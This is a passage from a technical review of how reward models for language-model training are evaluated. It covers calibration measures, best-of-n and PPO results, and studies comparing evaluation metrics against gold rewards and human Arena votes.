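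These results show that a margin term can improve the order of the rewards a little, but they are weaker evidence about the gaps themselves. Qin and colleagues compare the raw margins of different reward models and take a wider spread as a sign of a better one, but a model can widen its margins just by scaling up all its rewards. They also tested their reward models in use with best-of-n sampling only, because they considered PPO slow and potentially unstable. Razin and colleagues later proposed larger training margins as one possible way to raise reward variance, but left open whether this would speed up policy-gradient training.

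## Is a calibrated reward model a better one to optimise?

A calibrated reward model is right as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from its margins. A wider margin implies more confidence, so doubling every margin would make the model overconfident without changing how it ranks the answers.

### Two measures of calibration

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the experimenter sorts test pairs into bins by predicted probability. In each bin, the average prediction may differ from the share of pairs in which people really preferred the higher-scored answer. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

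ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |average prediction − actual share|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if people preferred the higher-scored answer and 0 if they did not. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a reward model leaves one of three margins on each of 1,000 pairs:

| Margin | Pairs | Predicted share | Actual share | Gap |
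|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 73% | 62% | 11 points |
| 2 | 300 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 4 | 200 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. In the top row, the squared error is 0.07 for the 62% of pairs that the model gets right and 0.53 for the rest, for an average of 0.25. Over all three rows, the Brier score is 0.21 and pair accuracy is 70.5%.

A model can have a low ECE without being informative. If the same model left a margin of 0.87 on every pair, it would always predict 70.5%, and its ECE would be zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of process reward models, warns that ECE can reward this kind of collapse. The Brier score penalises it, because a constant prediction can't separate safe choices from doubtful ones. If the experimenter counts every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* (2026) does, even a model that gives every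 answer the same reward has an ECE of zero, because it always predicts 50% and that is exactly right on average.

### Why rescaling leaves the picks alone

Multiply every reward by a positive constant c. If r(A) is greater than r(B), then c × r(A) is greater than c × r(B), so the order of any set of answers stays the same. Pair accuracy, best-of-k accuracy, recovery and every best-of-n pick depend only on that order, so none of them changes. But the margin m becomes cm, and the predicted odds go from e^m to e^(cm), which is the old odds raised to the power c. In the example above, the effects are as follows:

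| Rewards multiplied by | ECE | Brier score | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.198 | 70.5% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.213 | 70.5% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.254 | 70.5% |

With the rewards doubled, the Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get, yet best-of-n sampling returns the same answers in all three cases. Applying any strictly increasing function to the reward also leaves the picks unchanged. Conversely, the model that gives every answer the same reward is perfectly calibrated but picks at random. Calibration error alone therefore doesn't determine how good the selected answers are.

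The proof assumes that the system always keeps the top-scored answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a softer rule, which draws one of the candidates at random but favours those with high rewards, with a temperature T controlling how strongly. If each candidate's chance is proportional to e^(r/T), where r is its reward, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the scale of the rewards does matter under this rule.

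Landesberg tested the argument on the five judges whose correlations and recovery appear above. The method, isotonic regression, fits a non-decreasing function from judge scores to reference scores. On average, pooled correlation rose by about 23%, while recovery fell by about 0.3 percentage points. Recovery could change only because the fitted function can be flat in places, which turns small differences into ties. The proof makes this result almost inevitable, but a developer who tracked only pooled correlation would have recorded a large improvement.

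Landesberg also tried a version that took answer length into account. Pooled correlation rose by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points, but the share of untied pairs ranked correctly fell by 3.7 points. Length broke many ties, which helped recovery, but it did not reliably favour the better answer.

Some papers also use "calibration" for a different operation, removing a bias towards long answers. Suppose a 400-word answer has a reward of 3.0 and a 200-word answer has 2.8, and length alone adds 0.2 per 100 words. Subtracting that effect leaves 2.2 and 2.4, so the shorter answer is now picked. No increasing function of the reward could reverse the order like this, and the corrected rewards need not match any probability. *CHARM* (2025) uses the word in a similar way. It adjusts preference data using Chatbot Arena scores and retrains reward models on the adjusted data, which improved their accuracy,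 most of all on chat. Such methods can improve selection because they change the order of the answers.

### Does better calibration go with better results?

Among real reward models, calibration and accuracy tend to improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains reward models that output a probability for each quality grade. On RewardBench, the Qwen-2.5-32B baseline had 69.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.27. Two trained models of the same size reached 81.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.11 and 90.9% with an ECE of 0.05. These ECEs compare predicted grades (bad, normal or good) with labels, so they are not directly comparable to ECEs on preference pairs.

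Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, looked for the same tendency among Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2. For four candidates, the Bradley–Terry formula extends to

P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

The models' rankings by calibration error and on the benchmark correlated strongly, but not perfectly. The correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. However, the formula in the appendix omits the exponentials and divides each raw reward by the sum of the four. If the experiments used that formula, the results depend on an arbitrary constant that training on pairs does not determine, and negative rewards could produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Thies and colleagues trained no policies and leave the effect on training to future work.

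*RewardUQ* compares reward models that attach an uncertainty estimate to each reward. Some methods train several small add-ons to one language model and measure how much their rewards differ. Others randomly switch off parts of the network or calculate the uncertainty of a final linear layer. With the two base models that the study examines most closely, all the methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 on RewardBench. This is partly because tuning favoured settings with low calibration error. The study left out policy training in order to examine the uncertainty estimates by themselves.

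For a language-model judge, calibration depends heavily on how the experimenter obtains the probability. Landesberg compared two methods on 490 pairs. Asking the judge for the probability that answer A was better gave an average error of 0.12 across five bins, while reading the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" gave 0.27. In the top bin, the average token probability for A was 98%, but A won only 61% of the time.

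In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) went on to train Qwen3-1.7B as a policy on maths problems. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the gaps between rewards kept their size. Only the reward differed between runs. Two rewards came from judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One judge used the token probabilities of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and the other used a specially trained output layer. Both estimated the probability that a single answer is correct, not that people prefer one answer to another. Their outputs went through the same two-parameter adjustment, fitted beforehand on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

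The calibration figures below cover the 25,600 answers that each policy wrote during training:

| Reward | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Judge, token probabilities | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Judge, trained output layer | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The judge with half the calibration error produced a policy 1.3 points better, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to +3.1, and each reward had only one run. So Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company built the trained layer, leave open which judge trains the better policy.

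Even a clear gain would not have shown that calibration was the cause, because the better-calibrated judge also ranked the answers better. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, it ranked that answer first 59% of the time, against 52% for the other judge. A cleaner experiment would keep the ranking fixed and change only the probabilities.

### Fixed thresholds

Calibration matters when a system acts on the probability itself. For example, a developer might want to show users an answer only if it has at least a 90% chance of being correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry reward is not a probability, because training fixes only the differences between rewards, and that such uses need an extra step to convert rewards into probabilities. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the logistic function directly to a Skywork model's rewards,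 the result was a predicted probability of 90% where the true rate was 47%.

The conversion may not carry over to other kinds of prompt. Among answers that the paper's own judge scored above 0.9 before adjustment, 94% were right on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 74% were right on code. The share of wrong answers above that threshold was therefore about four times as high on code. Refitting the adjustment on 100 labelled code answers lowered the ECE on code from 0.14 to 0.09.

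Calibration also depends on how difficult the problems are. In a run on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still separated right answers from wrong ones well, so this overestimate would have harmed best-of-n sampling much less than a fixed threshold.

### The KL penalty and sums of rewards

When training includes a KL penalty, the scale of the rewards decides how far the policy moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the policy that maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence:

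best policy(y) ∝ starting policy(y) × e^(r(y)/λ)

Suppose the starting policy writes answers A and B equally often, A's reward is higher by 1, and λ is 1. When the best policy writes one of the two, it chooses A 73% of the time, which is also the predicted share of people who prefer A. If the rewards were doubled, it would choose A 88% of the time, and setting λ to 2 would return this to 73%.

A developer who tunes λ by trial and error therefore corrects for uniform overconfidence without measuring it. In that case, calibration mainly helps the developer reuse the same λ with another reward model. Calibration matters more if the overconfidence varies by topic. If the margins are twice as large as they should be on medical prompts and correct elsewhere, no single λ suits both kinds of prompt.

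Adding rewards together raises a similar problem. Multiplying a helpfulness reward by ten changes none of that model's own picks, but its sum with a harmlessness reward will then follow helpfulness almost alone. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a transformation that uses the predicted probabilities:

new reward = log σ(r(y) − r(reference answer))

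Here σ is the logistic function, so the new reward is the logarithm of the predicted chance that y beats a reference answer to the same prompt. Adding two such logarithms multiplies the two chances. Suppose answer A is 10 points above the reference on helpfulness and 3 below it on harmlessness, while answer B is 2 points above it on both. A has the higher plain sum, 7 to 4, but the products are 5% for A and 78% for B, because A's large lead in helpfulness can't make up for its probable harm.

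The product is the chance of beating the reference on both counts if the two judgements are independent and each reward model is calibrated. Even with calibrated models, the developer has to decide how much helpfulness justifies a given risk of harm.

### Knowing when to ask a person

If a developer can have people check only some prompts, the best ones to check are those with the highest expected benefit, which is the chance that the reward model's pick is wrong times the loss if it is. Checking a prompt with a 40% chance of losing 0.01 has an expected benefit of 0.004, while checking one with a 5% chance of losing 0.5 has an expected benefit of 0.025. Checking the second prompt therefore helps more, even though the reward model's pick is less likely to be wrong there.

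Landesberg simulated such a system on 500 prompts, using reference scores in place of the person. The system could consult these scores on a quarter of the prompts. The final answers had an average quality of 0.798 when it chose those prompts at random and 0.800 when it chose the ones with the smallest margin between the top two answers. The margin could hardly help, because nearly all the prompts had a tie for first place. The average was 0.808 when the system chose the prompts where the judge's scores had the widest 95% intervals, and perfect choices would have given 0.836.

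The judge's 95% intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, so they were far too narrow. They were still useful because, with a fixed budget, only their relative widths mattered. But a rule such as "ask a person whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%" would need accurate probabilities.

Another approach subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each reward, to steer the policy away from answers the reward model can't judge well. If answer A has a reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 2, and answer B has a reward of 2.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, subtracting the uncertainty makes B win by 2 to 1. If the model underestimated both uncertainties tenfold, A would win by 2.8 to 2.45. So errors in the uncertainty estimates, unlike a uniform rescaling of the rewards, can change best-of-n picks. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) therefore makes calibration a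 condition for using such penalties.

### Prompts on which people disagree

If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a calibrated margin is 0.41. The order alone can't distinguish this case from one in which everybody prefers A. Whether ECE can distinguish them depends on the labels. Suppose opinion splits 60 to 40 on every prompt. Against majority labels, a model that always gives the majority's choice 100% has an ECE of zero, and one that always gives it 60% has an ECE of 0.40. Against individual votes, the first model has an ECE of 0.40 and the second has an ECE of zero. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore treats calibration and the prediction of disagreement as separate abilities.

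Individual votes don't remove the problem entirely. If people are unanimous on half the prompts and split evenly on the other half, a model that always predicts 75% has an ECE of zero, even though it makes the same prediction for both kinds of prompt. The Brier score does reflect this failure. It would be 0.19 for this model and 0.13 for one that predicted 100% on the unanimous prompts and 50% on the others.

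Training data can also hide disagreement between annotators. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* criticises the Bradley–Terry loss for treating a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. This happens when the data record only the majority's choice for each pair. If they include every vote, the loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability that a response is preferred equals its share of the votes, so a reward model trained with the same loss can learn the right margin. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds vote-share labels from several annotations per pair, and compares reward models trained on them with one trained on majority labels.

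## Which metric predicts best when the gold reward is known?

A fair comparison has to apply every metric to the same reward models and then optimise a policy against each model. Wen and colleagues did this for pair accuracy, correlation, best-of-five recovery and calibration error. Their gold reward was a reward model, so they could score any answer and measure how much quality each policy lost.

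### Ten reward models, each in turn the truth

Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets into about 105,000 training pairs. They fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each after randomly flipping the labels on a different share of the pairs. They then treated each of the ten in turn as the gold reward and tested the other nine against it, which gives 90 combinations.

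Policy regret is the gold reward that a policy misses because its developer optimised it for some other reward model. Ideally, the comparison would be with the best policy at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, but nobody knows how to find that policy. Wen and colleagues therefore use a substitute, the normalised drop ratio:

normalised drop ratio = (G_tested − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

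Each G is a policy's average gold reward. G_start belongs to the starting policy, G_tested to the policy optimised for the tested reward model, and G_gold to the policy optimised for the gold reward with the same settings. If the three averages are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.2, the ratio is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.7. Despite the name, a higher ratio means less regret. A ratio of 1 means optimising for the tested reward model raised the average gold reward as much as optimising for the gold reward itself. A negative ratio means optimisation made the policy worse than the starting policy.

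The design needs only ten policies per optimisation method because each policy is reused. For example, the policy optimised for the third reward model is the standard for comparison when that model is gold, and it is one of the policies tested when any other model is gold.

For best-of-n sampling, the starting policy (also Llama-3-8B-Instruct) wrote 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, and all ten reward models scored every answer, giving 35 million scores. The policy optimised for the gold reward always returns the answer with the highest gold reward among the 1,280, so the normalised drop ratio here is recovery at n = 1,280. The other method was PPO without a KL penalty, so policies could move different distances from the starting policy, which may explain part of any difference in their gold reward.

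### Accuracy on the original pairs

Wen and colleagues first measured pair accuracy on RewardBench's own answers, using the gold reward to decide which answer in each pair was better. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO.

Another test measured how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate of the nine reward models. The score is 1 if that model produced the best policy, 1/2 if it produced the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. It averaged 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a random choice among the nine. Choosing by accuracy is clearly better than guessing, but it often misses the best reward model.

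Reward models with similar accuracy could still have very different regret. One reason is that accuracy, measured here as the share of pairs that two reward models order the same way, does not depend on which model is gold. The normalised drop ratio can change when the two are swapped, because a policy optimised for the first model may do well when scored by the second even if a policy optimised for the second does poorly when scored by the first.

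Wen and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker result to the method itself, which is less stable than best-of-n sampling and moves the policy further. PPO also uses the gaps between rewards, which accuracy ignores.

The PPO figure is uncertain. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis with several KL penalties, using what they describe as the same reward models. With no penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48, not 0.61, and the paper does not explain the difference. The correlation was 0.50 with a penalty of 0.01, 0.67 with 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. They conclude that a moderate penalty makes the outcome of PPO more predictable. This is plausible, but the two figures for no penalty differ by 0.13, which is a reason not to rely on differences of that size.

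### Five answers instead of two

The comparison of metrics used five answers per prompt. Most of the metrics were covered earlier with correlation and best-of-k tests, but three are new. The reciprocal rank of the pick is 1 if the answer the reward model scores highest is also the best by the gold reward, 1/2 if it is the second best, and so on. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engine research, scores the whole order but gives the top places more weight. Chatterjee's ξ sorts the answers from worst to best by the gold reward and measures how much the reward model's ranks jump from each answer to the next.

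The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the normalised drop ratio. The ± figures show how much that correlation varied when Wen and colleagues redrew the answers 64 times.

| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Pair accuracy, all ten pairs of five answers | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
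| Spearman's coefficient | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson's coefficient | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Best-of-five recovery | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Reciprocal rank of the pick | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Every ranking metric on five answers did slightly better than pair accuracy on two. Pair accuracy also improved when computed on five answers, so most of the gain came from the extra answers and not from a new formula. Without ties, Kendall's τ carries the same information as pair accuracy, so the two should have the same correlation with regret. But in the table their correlations differ by 0.009 for best-of-n sampling and 0.015 for PPO, so gaps of that size between other metrics are no reason to prefer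 one.

Chatterjee's ξ has the highest figure in both columns, and Wen and colleagues call it generally the best. But it would be an odd choice for a benchmark, because it gives a perfect order and a perfectly reversed order the same score. With five answers, both get the maximum of 0.5, since consecutive ranks differ by one in each. This did no harm here because none of the reward models came close to reversing the order.

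The extra answers improved stability more than they improved the average correlation. For best-of-n sampling, the spread in correlation across redrawn tests fell from 0.039 to 0.015. This matters to a developer who builds only one test, because a test with two answers per prompt is more likely to have a correlation well below the average.

Best-of-five recovery predicted best-of-n results no better than the other metrics did, although it measures the same thing with a smaller n (5 rather than 1,280). A set of five rarely contains the uncommon answers that a reward model badly overrates.

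Calibration error had almost no relationship with regret. This is expected in best-of-n sampling, because rescaling the rewards changes calibration but never changes which response has the highest reward. The training loss in this experiment also included a penalty on large rewards, which shrinks the margins but may not change the order of the responses.

### Which answers to test on

None of the metrics computed on five answers predicted best-of-n results as well as plain accuracy on RewardBench's original pairs, which scored 0.75. For PPO, all the ranking metrics predicted results better than that accuracy did. The choice of answers therefore mattered at least as much as the number of answers or the formula.

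Wen and colleagues also built tests from the answers of one language model at a time. These are the Spearman correlations between pair accuracy and the normalised drop ratio:

| Source of the answers | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B (the policy itself) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

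The policy's own answers gave the best prediction for PPO and the worst for best-of-n sampling. The spread over redrawn answers is 0.03 to 0.05 for each single-model test, so both results are uncertain.

How well accuracy predicts regret seems to depend more on the quality of the answers than on which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues collected many answers to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward and split the ranking into consecutive groups. They then made pairs by taking the better answer from one group and the worse answer from another. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy predicted regret best when the better answer came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, the best pairs combined a top answer with a middling one. The results for Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, fit this pattern. Its answers would mostly rank low, and they made the best single-model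 test for best-of-n sampling and the worst for PPO.

Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the policy harder, so it ends up writing answers near the top of the ranking, where the reward model has to be right. This makes sense for PPO but does not fully explain the other half of the finding. Best-of-n sampling with 1,280 answers also keeps only a top answer, so one would expect the order near the top to matter there too.

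### When the prompts differ

A benchmark's prompts are rarely the ones a developer will use in training. To see how much this matters, Wen and colleagues computed accuracy and regret separately for each of RewardBench's categories. With best-of-n sampling, accuracy on a category usually predicted regret on that category well. Regret on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on the other categories. For code, the correlation between accuracy and regret was 0.72.

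With PPO, this pattern did not hold. Accuracy on maths had a correlation of only 0.15 with regret on maths, and accuracy on safety predicted regret on chat (0.61) better than accuracy on chat did (0.35). Wen and colleagues suggest that the categories influence each other during PPO because every update changes the same weights, whereas best-of-n sampling handles each prompt separately. The small number of chat prompts is probably another reason, because it makes accuracy on chat a noisy measure. Its correlations varied by about 0.1 when the answers were redrawn.

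In another experiment, GPT-4o reworded a growing share of the test prompts, or replaced them with new prompts of the same kind. Rewording had little effect on predictions for best-of-n sampling, but the correlation with PPO results fell steadily as the share rose.

Later work supports this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results of policy-gradient training much worse than accuracy on prompts from the training set. Malik and colleagues found that reward models that came from a different base model than the policy, or were trained on different prompts, scored well on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-n sampling but lagged behind in PPO.

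### More prompts or more answers?

Five answers per prompt take more resources than two, so the comparison above favours the larger sets. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared tests with the same total number of answers. More answers per prompt generally predicted regret better than more prompts did, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. The advantage also held when Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was the policy.

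Much of this advantage comes from having more pairs. A thousand answers form 500 pairs when spread over 500 prompts, two to each, but 2,000 pairs when spread over 200 prompts, five to each. If a program or a stronger reward model grades each answer separately, the extra pairs require no extra grading.

People usually compare answers, however, and each comparison costs money. To model this, Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who sort the answers to each prompt by comparing two at a time, with a fixed number of comparisons. The annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in gold reward doubled, so they are right 88% of the time when the gold rewards differ by 1 and 73% when they differ by 0.5.

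Under this budget, more answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n sampling, but with a small budget the benefit shrank quickly as the number of answers grew. More answers had no significant advantage for PPO. Wen and colleagues leave out this exception in their conference slides and say that, with a fixed budget, adding answers is more effective than adding prompts.

The weaker result makes sense because ranking five answers takes up to seven comparisons with an efficient method, and the ranking gives all ten pairs. So 700 comparisons can produce either 700 pairs on 700 prompts or 1,000 pairs on 100 prompts, which is 43% more pairs but a seventh as many prompts. One mistaken comparison can also misplace an answer relative to several others. On this evidence, a developer who has to pay for comparisons and plans to train with PPO has little reason to prefer larger sets. The case for larger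 sets is much stronger where a program can check the answers, as in maths and code.

### Random noise and other kinds of error

The ten reward models share a base model and a pool of training pairs, and differ only in how many labels were flipped at random. Random flips make a reward model less reliable without biasing it toward long answers or confident wording. The errors are therefore close to pure noise, the case in which pair accuracy alone determines recovery. These conditions were about as favourable to accuracy as possible, yet it reached only 0.75.

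The same feature may explain why the ranking metrics came out nearly equal. If reward models differ mainly in how noisy they are, any sensible metric will rank them in roughly the same order. To tell the metrics apart, a study would need reward models that make different kinds of mistakes, such as S and T, which have the same pair accuracy but very different picks.

The 90 combinations are also far from independent. Each policy appears in 18 of them, nine times under test and nine times as the standard, so one lucky PPO run affects a fifth of the data. The ± figures cover only the variation from redrawing answers, not how the results might change with ten other reward models or a second round of PPO.

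Wen and colleagues also compared reward models that differed in size (Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and reward models that differed in the amount of training data, using only best-of-n sampling. Accuracy predicted regret much less well in the second set, possibly because those reward models were so similar. Reward models that are almost equally good are hard to rank with any test, so these correlations depend on the set of reward models as well as on the metric.

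*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, a study from 2025, comes closest to a replication with real differences. It covers 14 public reward models of various kinds and uses the correctness of maths solutions as the gold reward. The outcome is how far the reward model's score and the gold reward drift apart as n rises to 1,024. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* reports squared correlations (r²) between this outcome and 16 test designs, of which four matter most here:

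| Test design | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as policy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct as policy |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's maths pairs | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One right and one wrong answer | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One right and nine wrong, pair accuracy | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| One right and nine wrong, best-of-ten accuracy | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The formula did matter here, because the last two rows use the same answers, yet requiring the right answer to beat all nine wrong ones predicted the outcome better than averaging over the nine pairs. Adding answers without the stricter rule improved the prediction little. But the stricter rule had no such advantage for PPO. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for the drift reached only 0.74 for performance after PPO, while another design exceeded 0.83.

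The first row contradicts Wen and colleagues, who found that RewardBench's pairs worked best. Answer length probably explains the difference. The correct solutions in RewardBench's maths section were written by people and average 219 tokens, while machine-written step-by-step solutions average 407. Public reward models differ in how much they favour length, so these pairs partly measure that preference. Ten reward models that differ only in label noise favour length to much the same degree, so the flaw in the pairs has no visible effect.

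In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) proves how much an evaluator, such as a reward model, can lose in the worst case at a given score. With five answers per prompt, a pair accuracy of 90% guarantees nothing, because one wrong pair in ten is enough to put a worthless answer ahead of the only good one on every prompt. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5% of the gold reward's range requires an accuracy of at least 99.5%. In four large audits of automatic evaluators, Viola found that 766 of 798 pooled correlations were also too low to rule out the largest possible loss.

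In policy-gradient training with varied reward models, the correlations were much lower than the 0.6 to 0.7 that Wen and colleagues found. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, chosen for their wide range of scores on RewardBench 2, and ran each combination three times. They used RLOO for training and ArmoRM as the gold reward. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts and with the same gold reward. Their training method and policies also differed from those of Wen and colleagues, so the kind of reward model may not fully explain the lower correlations.

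Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy predicts poorly because it counts harmless errors. Policy-gradient training generally makes an answer less likely if its reward is below the policy's average on that prompt. Suppose the average is 1.0 and the reward model gives 0.4 to the better of two answers and 0.6 to the worse. The order is wrong, but training will tend to make both less likely. Their harm-aware accuracy does not penalize such errors. This is an approximation, because making the better answer less likely does harm if it was the best one the policy could write.

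A reward model's error can even help training. Suppose a policy often writes a fairly good answer, worth 0.8, and rarely writes an excellent one, worth 1. If it is trained on the true values, it may get stuck on the fairly good answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives that answer a low reward prevents this. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with that gain also stayed below 0.4.

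## Which metric predicted what people preferred after training?

The studies by Wen and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues used a reward model as the ground truth. Frick and colleagues instead had people vote on the trained policies' responses. They used these votes to check Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark they released in October 2024.

### Votes and checkable answers

PPE combines two test sets. One holds 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of answers by 20 leading models of the time. The prompts span about 121 languages, though more than half are in English.

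The main score on this set is pair accuracy, leaving out ties. Each vote records which two systems wrote the answers, so the rewards can also be used to rank the 20 systems. Frick and colleagues compare that ranking with the one from the votes, using Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. They also use row-wise Pearson correlation, which compares each system's win rates against the other 19 as computed from the rewards and from the votes. Three more metrics measure how confidently and how correctly the rewards separate the systems.

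Single votes are hard to predict. The best reward model matched 66.6% of them, and the best combination of language-model judges matched 68.6%. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel matched 59.8%. It evidently just picks the longer answer, since it was right on only 6% of the votes where the shorter answer won. Three of the nine reward models in the trial described below did worse than this baseline.

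The other set has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, and a program checks every answer. The prompts come from existing benchmarks for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), maths (MATH), science (GPQA), code (MBPP-Plus) and following instructions (IFEval). All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same language model, one of four, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. They also asked the models to include explanatory comments in their code, because some otherwise wrote almost the same program every time.

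This set yields best-of-k curves, pair accuracy on five pairs per prompt, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers that score above each threshold against the share of incorrect ones that do. The area under it is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer outscores a randomly drawn incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. Before computing the AUC, Frick and colleagues rescale the rewards on each prompt to run from 0 to 1, which removes most of the arbitrary shifts between prompts.

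Many of the curves peak and then fall as k grows, most visibly on code. InternLM2-7B-Reward's picks from Claude 3 Haiku's answers were correct 56.5% of the time at the best k and 46.2% at k = 32, averaged over the five benchmarks. For Athene-RM-70B, the figures were 63.3% and 60.5%.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

For the trial, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular general-purpose reward models with high scores on RewardBench. Each one labelled answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8,000 prompts. They then trained Llama on the resulting pairs with DPO, using the same settings every time. Chatbot Arena supplied 7,000 of the prompts, and MMLU-Pro and MATH supplied 500 each. None of the MMLU-Pro or MATH prompts are in PPE, but some of the Arena prompts may be, because they came from the same pool of 50,000 votes as PPE's own.

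Frick and colleagues then tested the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models. Users saw the models' names only after voting. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 per model, and Frick and colleagues converted these into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Reward model | Policy's Arena score | Accuracy on votes | AUC on correctness | Average best-of-k score | Spearman's coefficient over 20 systems |
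|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.682 | 0.650 | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.615 | 0.579 | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.602 | 0.573 | 0.76 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.619 | 0.597 | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.599 | 0.567 | 0.89 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.95 |
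| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.620 | 0.598 | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.605 | 0.574 | 0.86 |

The starting policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The gap between the first policy and the last is only 44 points, which means the first would win about 56% of votes against the last. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The votes clearly separate the top four policies from the bottom four, but give little evidence of the order within either group.

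### Which metrics matched the votes

Frick and colleagues found that pair accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of a policy's Arena score. On the correctness set, AUC and pair accuracy did better than the best-of-k summaries, and maths was the most informative single benchmark. The metrics that rank whole systems had almost no predictive value. The published scores give these Pearson correlations with the nine Arena scores:

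| Metric | All nine reward models | Without the two Athene models |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy on votes | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| AUC on correctness | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Pair accuracy on correctness | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Average best-of-k score | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Best-of-k score at k = 32 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
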